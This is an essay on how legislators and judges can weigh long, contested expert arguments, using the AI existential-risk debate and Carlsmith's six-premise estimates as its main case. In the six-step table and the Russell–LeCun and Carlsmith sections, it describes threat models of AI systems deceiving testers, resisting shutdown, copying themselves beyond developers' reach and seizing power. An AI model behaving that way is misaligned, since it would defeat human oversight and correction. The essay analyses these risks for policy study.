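# How non-specialist decision makers can assess long, contested expert arguments

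## The problem: long arguments, rival experts and a lay decision maker

Legislators, judges and jurors often have to decide questions that require knowledge they do not have. A court may need to know whether a drug causes birth defects, or a parliament whether a new kind of reactor is safe enough to license. They usually ask an expert. This works tolerably well when the experts agree and someone can explain their reasoning in an afternoon, but badly when qualified people contradict one another and each side's case rests on a long series of steps that the decision maker has never studied.

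The dispute over severe risks from artificial intelligence has both features. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting collapse) at 99%. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. Field (2025) reports both estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Yampolskiy and LeCun both know far more about AI than almost any legislator.

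Philosophers, courts, forecasters and governments have tried several ways to help lay decision makers, who have the authority to decide but no training in the field at issue. These decision makers can judge the experts instead of the argument, or check the argument one step at a time. Opposing experts can argue before a judge, give numerical estimates under fixed rules, or agree in advance on what would change their minds. A government can put the question to a panel of citizens or rely on a standing scientific body.

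### Inferential distance

Inferential distance is the number of concepts and steps a listener must acquire before they can understand and judge an argument. The idea comes from the blog post *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) by Yudkowsky, who has since become one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI. His example is a biologist defending evolution as the simplest explanation of the evidence. A physicist finds this a strong argument because they have learned how simple theories kept succeeding in the history of science. Most other people find it only mildly interesting. According to the glossary of the discussion forum LessWrong, a biologist talking to someone with no scientific background would first have to explain what counts as evidence and why some kinds are better than others, and a short conversation has no room for that.

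Yudkowsky claims that explainers and listeners both underestimate how many steps an explanation needs. Explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. Listeners expect to see the point in one step. When they can't, they conclude that the speaker is crazy or arrogant, and the speaker concludes that they are idiots. He traces the habit to prehistoric bands of at most 200 people, in which everyone shared the same background knowledge and nobody had to explain more than one new concept at a time. He offers no experimental evidence for these claims, and the evolutionary explanation would be hard to test.

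Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez's account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's post as practical advice and describes the misunderstandings that came up. Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. One parliamentarian answered the whole case by saying that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

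However, anyone whose argument fails to persuade can say that the audience lacks the background. Sometimes that is true, but an astrologer can say it too, so saying it does not show that the argument is sound.

### An argument in six steps

The case that advanced AI could escape human control is a good example of a long argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that appear in this argument, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. The argument runs roughly as the following chain.

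| Step | Claim | What a newcomer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system on data and cannot read off from the result what it will do. | *Training*, as opposed to programming |
| 2 | Companies are turning these systems into agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. | *Agency*: the difference between a tool that answers and a system that acts |
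| 3 | Training can leave a system with a goal that matches the intended one during tests and departs from it elsewhere. | *Goal misgeneralisation*: good behaviour in training does not settle which goal the system has learned |
| 4 | Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding correction. | *Instrumental convergence*: very different goals lead to the same sub-goals |
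| 5 | A system that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. | *Situational awareness* and *strategic deception* |
| 6 | A capable enough system could put itself beyond its developers' reach, for instance by copying itself to other computers, and nobody could bring it back. | *Autonomous replication*, and what "loss of control" means |

An argument with six steps is not unusual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The typical chain of reasoning had four to seven premises. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated.

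Even the last term in the chain, "loss of control", has no agreed definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared official and academic definitions and found that they differ. Some, including the one in the International AI Safety Report, imply that people have no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any scenario in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, covers many ordinary software faults. A legislator who accepts that loss of control is likely may therefore have accepted only that systems will malfunction, or that people will lose control of AI with no clear way to regain it.

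Summaries of the evidence are also easy to misread. Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control "weakly plausible", which sounds like a low probability but means that evidence exists and has serious limitations. Their evidence also stops at systems from mid-2025, well behind the present frontier. With demonstrations of individual behaviours, the risk is reading too much into them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats them as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. A minister who hears that an AI system deceived its testers has learned about only one step in the argument for loss of control.

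### Two experts and one novice

Distance would matter less if the listener could trust the speaker. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such trust is often rational, even though the layperson has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for a claim, but those reasons concern the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig concluded that rational laypeople should not make up their own minds on matters of expertise unless there are grounds to suspect bias or bad faith. They may raise objections, but the expert decides whether an objection is any good.

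In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called such trust "at least partially blind", and then simply blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks "blind" goes too far, because it suggests that nobody could be rationally justified in trusting one expert over another. In what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none they are confident enough to rely on, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can justifiably treat one of the two as more credible on the question at hand, and on what basis. His answer is a guarded yes, based on five possible sources of evidence about the experts.

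Hardwig offers much less help when experts disagree. He says the layperson must then suspend belief or arrive at a belief on an admittedly nonrational basis. That position is defensible for a private citizen but not much use to a legislature, where suspending belief usually means leaving the law as it is.

A long argument is more likely to contain a mistaken step, and it is also harder for a novice to assess. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* when it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. The novice may not know the vocabulary, or may understand the statement and still have no way to assess it. Novices also struggle to judge whether the premises support the conclusion, and they rarely know the standard rebuttals. Each added step repeats these difficulties, until a novice who feels that something is missing cannot tell whether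 the gap is in the argument or in their own knowledge.

Suppose a legislator hears that an AI system would resist being switched off and objects that machines have no survival instinct. Proponents will reply that the claim does not assume an instinct, only that a system cannot finish its task once it is off. Yet Koçak and colleagues found a similar objection among the optimists on the podcast, some of them specialists, who argue that AI lacks the drives that would motivate such harm because it is designed rather than evolved. The legislator cannot tell whether they have misunderstood the claim or raised a point that experts still dispute, and Hardwig would tell them to drop the objection even though it still seems good to them.

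Newcomers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss a premise that rival experts would dispute, because the speaker leaves out what everyone in their own circle accepts. Newcomers can't check some other premises however much they study, because they lack access to the necessary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how AI developers test and monitor their systems.

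### The distance among AI experts

Experts are laypeople in most of their own discipline. Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Field found something similar in AI. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning terms and four AI safety terms. They also rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages.

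The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. The first group wanted AI that surpasses humans to arrive sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms.

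Field's headline figure is that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the body of the paper). This is weaker than it sounds, because 43% in the same survey agreed that such risks are generally overstated. A fair number of people must therefore have agreed with both statements.

The familiarity figures are more striking. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, although the fourth step of the chain above depends on it. For scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the share was 58%. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence; in his results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

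Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about the risks. Among those who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with its premises, but his data cannot show this. Learning the concepts may cause concern, or concerned people may seek out the concepts. Recruitment could also explain part of the link, since most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that supported the survey, and such people are both worried and well read on the subject. A sceptic could even argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity, because the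 most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Field's reading passages might have helped to show whether familiarity causes concern, but they had no clear effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after an hour-long talk and discussion at Harvard. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with the estimates, which is in tension with Field's result. The audience chose to attend, there was no control group, and Soares was the speaker. Exposure to the argument can evidently change newcomers' estimates, but the survey doesn't show whether they understood it or merely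 found it persuasive.

### What a legislator decides and what a judge decides

Legislators make rules for everyone and can take up almost any question at almost any time. In September 2026, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senator Hawley had demanded answers to 16 questions about a cyberattack that followed from an OpenAI test, and that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Legislators don't have to meet a standard of proof in making such choices. They may act on a small probability of a very large harm, or decline to act on a likely harm because the remedy costs too much.

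Time and staff are the tighter limits. García Martínez reports that members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly for constituents, and that her briefings lasted 45 minutes. She opened with the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, because she lacked the standing to make the claim herself. One in three of the lawmakers she met then publicly backed the campaign. By her own account, then, much of the persuasion came from deference to the signatories, before she began the argument.

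AI also covers many subjects. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, members raised concerns about chatbots handling government data, pornographic likenesses and military systems that might refuse to use lethal force, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Experts offer little help in choosing among such concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks, and under 27% picked the most popular one.

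A judge has a narrower question to answer, about one dispute, on evidence that the parties bring and pay for, often over months or years. In American courts the judge may first have to decide whether a jury should hear an expert at all. From 1923 the governing test was general acceptance in the expert's field; since 1993, as Goldman notes, that has been one criterion among several. The judge cannot choose an easier question or wait a decade for better science. But if the evidence leaves the matter undecided, the judge can rule against the party with the burden of proof, while Hardwig's layperson and legislatures have no equivalent rule.

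### Four tests for a method

Any method for helping these decision makers has to improve their *accuracy*, meaning that they reach true beliefs, or probabilities that match how often things happen, more reliably with it than without it.

*Independence from one community* is a separate matter, because experts who share training, funders, venues and assumptions can all agree and still provide little more evidence than one of them would alone. In AI, the people who know the safety arguments best have often built careers on them, and many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that sell them. A useful check is whether experts from a different community would give the same answer.

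*Legitimacy* requires that the people who must live under the decision can see that someone with the authority to decide did so by a fair procedure, and did not just approve what specialists had already settled. Even a highly accurate method could fail to meet this requirement.

Another issue is *feasibility in the time available*. The Springfield News-Sun reported that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, faced with the prospect of regulating AI, enrolled in a master's degree in machine learning at 73. This is an admirable way to narrow the gap in background knowledge, but hardly any of his colleagues could do the same before the next vote.

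## Judging the experts instead of the argument

A legislator without a degree in machine learning can still find out a good deal about the people who have one. Jurors do this with eyewitnesses. They did not see the crime, but they can learn whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can check a scientific expert in a similar way. If so, the length of the argument matters much less, because the novice needs evidence about the two opposing experts and not about every step of an argument that took them years to learn.

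The approach also suits a democracy. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, writes that public policy should rest on good science and have democratic legitimacy, yet most citizens cannot assess the science. She thinks this tension goes away if citizens can reliably tell whom to trust, and that a high-school education and web access are enough for that.

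### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman begins with how the experts argue, and distinguishes two ways a debate can justify a listener's belief. In *direct* justification, the listener comes to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion, which novices can rarely do with a technical argument. In *indirect* justification, the listener infers from the way someone argues that they know more than their opponent. For example, if one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence and the other offers none in return, a novice who can't judge the rebuttals may still reasonably conclude that the first expert knows the subject better and is more likely to be right.

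To judge experts by how they debate, a novice has to watch a real exchange and tell a rebuttal from a change of subject. Goldman admits that quick, smooth answers may only show that an expert has been coached. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, goes further and gives debating performance almost no weight. His example is a German talk show from January 2019 on whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harm people at levels near the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick and had common sense on his side. Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited countless studies. Köhler came across slightly better. But viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that he ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides, while Wichmann had, and that most scientists in the field agreed with Wichmann.

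The novice can also ask what other experts think. Agreement among many experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently, since a guru's followers add nothing to what the guru has already said. Degrees, professional accreditation and appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who assess other experts) also provide evidence, though Goldman points out that they too rest on agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. So the novice needs a reason to trust the examiners. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which found little proven expertise despite the many credentials.

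Interests are often easier to look up. Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Companies may prefer to sponsor research on their most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't show which papers were wrong, but it is a good reason to ask who paid. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect. Researchers competing for funds may all overstate their evidence to outsiders, leaving the novice no unbiased colleague to compare them with.

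Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. Novices can sometimes score an expert's past answers even in a field they know nothing about, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone in Santa Fe that day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some knowledge that others lack. Novices can then extend some trust to the people that expert trains or vouches for. This works only if the expert has made predictions that outsiders can eventually check and the novice has access to the record, which a juror listening to two expert witnesses usually does not have.

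### Anderson's criteria and the climate case

Anderson turns these ideas into something closer to a checklist. Her scale of expertise starts with laypeople and rises through people with science degrees and PhDs in other fields, scientists who publish in the field, and scientists whose work others build on, to the field's leaders, who hold major prizes and academy memberships. Testimony should count for more at each higher level, and for much more once someone is active in research.

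Signs of *dishonesty* include conflicts of interest, faked or cherry-picked data, quotations taken out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Anderson also looks for *epistemic responsibility*, meaning that experts answer to others who know the subject. Someone fails this test by avoiding peer review, by promoting theories that the public knows to be baseless, or by repeating a claim after others have refuted it. She imagines a denier of evolution who says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. Someone who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

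Finally, the layperson should look for a *consensus* of trustworthy experts in literature reviews, surveys of researchers and statements by leading scientific bodies. Anderson recommends suspending judgment until there is a consensus, then accepting it even if a handful of scientists dissent.

She tested the checklist on global warming, using only Wikipedia and the first results of a web search. A review of the peer-reviewed literature had found that 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In a survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly, as did thirty-two national science academies. The organisers of the opposing Oregon Petition claimed 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 signatories said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences.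 The organisers had also sent out a report formatted to look like an article in a prestigious journal, with a fake volume number.

In 2010, only half of Americans believed that most scientists thought warming was happening. Anderson concludes that people can judge experts but often aren't disposed to, and she blames misleading news reports, political segregation and the influence of people's values. In one experiment she cites, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and impressive qualifications of supposed climate authors. When the author warned of high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When an equally qualified author called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did. Many participants seem to have judged the expert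 by the conclusion, which is the reverse of what Anderson's method requires.

In 2020, the philosopher Johnny Brennan proposed that novices examine themselves as critically as they examine the experts, asking how they came to trust one and what biases might be at work. He was only guardedly optimistic, because people who already hold a wrong opinion most need criteria for judging experts and are the least likely to use them well. They may also lack the knowledge to use them at all. Brennan gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. He regards Happer as an outsider to the field but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that the problem is worse than Brennan realised, since climate science draws heavily on physics.

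### Levy's objection

Levy agrees that the criteria pick out the right features and that people use them. But he argues that in a long-running dispute, a novice can't apply them well without the expertise they were meant to replace.

Climate contrarians often admit that most experts disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. To assess that claim, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy, because no scientist can check everything, and the right amount varies by field. Credentials don't settle the matter either, since Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the contrarians. Contrarians also point out that mainstream scientists need grants and want prestige, so the novice has to work out which side's incentives bias it more. The two sides may also dispute what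 counts as a success in an expert's track record. For example, researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered death rates, and a novice would have to settle questions like that before scoring economists' warnings about lockdowns.

Levy compares the novice to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who passes judgment on a question in someone else's field. Philosophers generally treat such judgments as unreliable, and a novice knows even less than the trespasser. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only for people with relevant skills and a refined sense of whom to defer to, which novices lack.

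According to Levy, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities, scientific academies and mainstream newspapers will trust the people these institutions endorse. A climate sceptic reasons in the same way from different institutions, and telling the sceptic to check credentials changes nothing. Levy advises people to "trust well", but concedes that this advice may not be very useful. He would rather improve the epistemic environment, so that reliable sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (2025), Simpson and Handfield object that a similar position in Levy's earlier book demands uncritical deference to apparent experts. Levy replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (2025) that they badly mischaracterise his view.

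### How far the objection reaches

The objection is convincing for old disputes with capable people on both sides. Levy says that if a criterion could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it. But questions often reach a legislature before anyone there has checked anything. A legislator who hears that 31,000 scientists reject global warming can find out, without knowing any climatology, that few of them claim a degree in a relevant subject.

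Levy could answer that this member is trusting Wikipedia. That is true, but people who disagree about the climate can agree about who holds which degree. The best reply to Levy is that extending trust from what both sides accept to what they dispute is progress, and most justification works this way. A legislature can also often require witnesses to disclose who funds them, which Levy's novice cannot do. It still has to decide how much the funding matters, so this answers Levy only in part.

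The criteria are also better at ruling people out than at ranking those who remain. Grundmann notes that fraud or bias is a reason to discount what someone says, but that honesty doesn't make anyone an expert. To identify the better expert, he relies on membership of the scientific community, as long as that community follows its own standards, and on agreement within it. He accepts that laypeople must begin by trusting science as an institution, which concedes much of Levy's case.

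However, people may be able to learn whom to trust without already trusting someone. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, built a simulation from the answers of 376 people who had judged how probable each of 1,200 general knowledge claims was. In every round, each simulated agent took a random claim and consulted another agent, at first also chosen at random. If the other agent's answer was closer to the truth, the first agent became more likely to consult that agent again. Over time the agents came to rely on the most accurate among them, and they did so faster when they pooled their experience. They had no information about credentials and did not reason about reliability. But the simulation revealed the true answer in every round, and legislators facing a long-running dispute seldom find out which side is right.

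Levy has since offered a different ground for trust. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026), he argues that laypeople can't judge experts' replies to objections any better than they can judge the objections, but can still dismiss an objection by reasoning that experts would have dealt with it by now if it were any good. This works when experts reliably take up good objections and change their minds when they should, and when the subject is prominent enough that laypeople would hear about the change. Levy admits that someone who trusts bad science could reason the same way and notice no difference. A private citizen may have to accept that risk, but a legislator has to give reasons in public to people who trust different sources.

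### The criteria in the AI dispute

Climate science is an easy case for Anderson because nearly all her criteria favour the same side. In the dispute over severe risks from AI, they often give mixed or inconclusive results.

*Performance in argument.* In 2019 Yann LeCun argued on Facebook with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Russell described a simple model of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a human might switch it off first, its best plan includes disabling the human. LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Each man responded to the other's points, so neither fails Anderson's test of responsibility. A novice could read the whole exchange and still not know whether such safeguards would work, the point they disagree about.

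*Agreement of other experts.* Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that García Martínez used to open her briefings, and LeCun did not. A list of signatures doesn't show how experts are divided. Field's survey gives a better idea, and it found far less agreement than the 97% among climatologists. The result depends on who is counted. Counting only the respondents who knew the safety concepts would make it more alarming, but a sceptic would object that this selects for worried people. The numbers also don't show how many of these experts reached their views independently.

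*Appraisal by those who certify experts.* LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award and are all at the top of Anderson's scale, but they disagree about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky has no university degree and would start at the bottom, although the safety argument owes a great deal to him. It is also unclear which field the scale should measure, because building neural networks is a different skill from predicting the behavior of far more capable systems. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) argues that expertise in a field does not guarantee authority on a particular question. That authority depends on how well founded the person's belief about the question is, which a prize does not certify.

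*Interests and biases.* LeCun worked for Meta for about twelve years and then left to start an AI company, so he has had a financial interest in the public and regulators not fearing AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks, which counts in his favour. But people who warn of catastrophe have interests too. Some run organisations whose donors share their fears, and some sell books. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the extinction statement. Their signatures could be an admission against their own interest, or a way to advertise a very powerful product and seek rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The financial interests are easy to find in this case, but Levy is right that a novice can't tell from them whose judgment the money has distorted.

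*Track record.* Both sides have made predictions that went wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train them. In 2022 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman podcast that no system trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. Neither mistake is much evidence about extinction, and people disagree about whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term risks. A deeper problem may be that nobody has had repeated experience of machines far more capable than people. According to *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, true expertise develops only where cues are reliably linked to outcomes and people have a chance to learn those links. Engineers sometimes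 succeed at things nobody has done before, such as the first moon landing, but the moon landing's engineers could test many of the parts beforehand. AI researchers disagree about how much tests on today's systems reveal about later ones.

Levy's account also fits the AI case poorly. His climate sceptic goes wrong by starting from unreliable sources. A legislator who starts with researchers at leading universities, winners of major scientific prizes and staff at the most successful laboratories will find disagreement about AI within each group, so even someone who trusts reliable sources has no single view to adopt.

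Anderson's rule for such cases is to suspend judgment until there is a consensus. A legislator can apply it claim by claim. Experts are nowhere near a consensus on the probability of catastrophe. They agree more that technical researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, although only about a tenth of the people Field contacted answered his survey. That level of agreement might justify paying for safety research, but it would be a weak basis for banning a technology or for deciding to leave it alone.

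## Checking the argument one step at a time

A legislator who can't tell which expert to trust can still find out exactly what the experts disagree about. Someone first has to split the argument into premises, the separate claims that together support the conclusion. Some premises are empirical, so evidence or the passage of time could show they are wrong. Others are conceptual and depend on what a word means or what people value. A layperson will struggle to judge a claim about how neural networks learn, but may know as much as any engineer about whether companies take risks to beat a competitor or governments react in time to a disaster.

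Non-specialists can also do some of the work of splitting an argument into steps. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reduces their case to three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI system with what people want, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an article by a journalist in The Argument, identifies three explicit premises in the same book and two implicit ones that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend.

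### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known version of the argument with a number on every step. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, which could happen without anyone dying.

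In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He had also received reviews from philosophers and AI researchers, including Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave very different numbers.

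| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Timelines*: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| *Incentives*: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| *Alignment difficulty*: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
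| *High-impact failures*: some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| *Disempowerment*: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| *Catastrophe*: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% |

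Every probability assumes that the premises above it are true. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is therefore not the chance that AI takes power from humanity. It is the chance in a world where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. To get the total, he multiplies:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new numbers for the premises.

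Carlsmith gives a reason for each number. He leaves a 20% chance that incentives turn out weak, because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any one system that plans and understands power. On alignment difficulty, he thinks developers will struggle to control the goals of systems they train by rewarding good behaviour, but he also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system deceives its testers. He expects warnings before any trillion-dollar failure, but also expects the less responsible companies to press ahead and put pressure on the others. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world could suffer that much damage and still recover control. He admits he hasn't thought much about the 95% for the last premise.

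The table shows where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed, which their totals of 5% and 1% do not. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Multiplied together, their numbers for those three premises come to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their total was lower because they were much more confident that people would then prevent or contain the damage. Replacing only Carlsmith's figures for high-impact failures and disempowerment with theirs cuts his total from 5% to about 0.25%. A legislator who heard only the totals might wrongly assume that the superforecasters were less worried about the technology.

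This matters for a legislature because both of those premises depend partly on how regulators and governments respond to early warnings, which legislators know something about and can change. By contrast, Carlsmith regards the last premise, where the estimates are 40% and 95%, as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and gives this as one reason not to defer to the superforecasters on it. Legislators can't judge from a forecaster's record how bad it would be for humanity to survive without being in charge.

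### How far small changes move the total

A reader who agrees with Carlsmith in general but thinks he is slightly too optimistic might add ten percentage points to his probability for every premise except the last. This raises the total from 5% to 12%. Subtracting ten points instead lowers it to just under 2%. Carlsmith would not find either set of estimates outrageous, yet one total is nearly seven times the other. His own low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

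Carlsmith wrote in April 2021, before companies were selling AI agents that carry out long tasks. Someone starting today would probably assign higher probabilities to the premises about timelines and incentives, but setting both to 100% raises the overall estimate only to about 10% if the later probabilities stay the same. Those might change too, since faster progress would leave less time to make the systems safe.

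The reviewers' totals ran from far below 1% to more than 77%. An estimate that varies this much can't settle a vote, and a single probability may not be the right way to express so much ignorance. Decision makers can still use the figures for each premise to find out which disagreements matter most.

### The objection that long arguments usually fail

Many people, including many sceptical forecasters, distrust any long argument about the future because each step is another chance to be wrong. If six steps each have a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before are true, the chance that all six are true is 53%. At 80% each, it is 26%, and with ten steps it falls to 11%. A speaker can therefore make every step sound likely and still reach a conclusion that is probably false.

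Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. He has a background sense that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also points out that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for being worried about it.

The objection is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't identify a mistake in any step. It can also be turned against reassuring arguments. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, imagines someone who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers address it seriously and competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leaves humanity with a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares was illustrating a style of argument and did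 not endorse these numbers. Carlsmith correctly replied that humanity might well survive without all three conditions. But the example shows that the result depends heavily on which outcome someone chooses to describe as having many requirements.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

According to Yudkowsky, the greater danger is that splitting an argument makes almost anything look unlikely. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* traces such failures to three mistakes.

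The biggest mistake is often to treat connected steps as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of three bad events has a 90% chance of happening. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each event then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the events tend to happen together, so the true chance of all three is about 36%. To estimate each step correctly, a forecaster has to imagine that the earlier events have already happened and ask how much that would change their view of the world. For example, Trump's early victories were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

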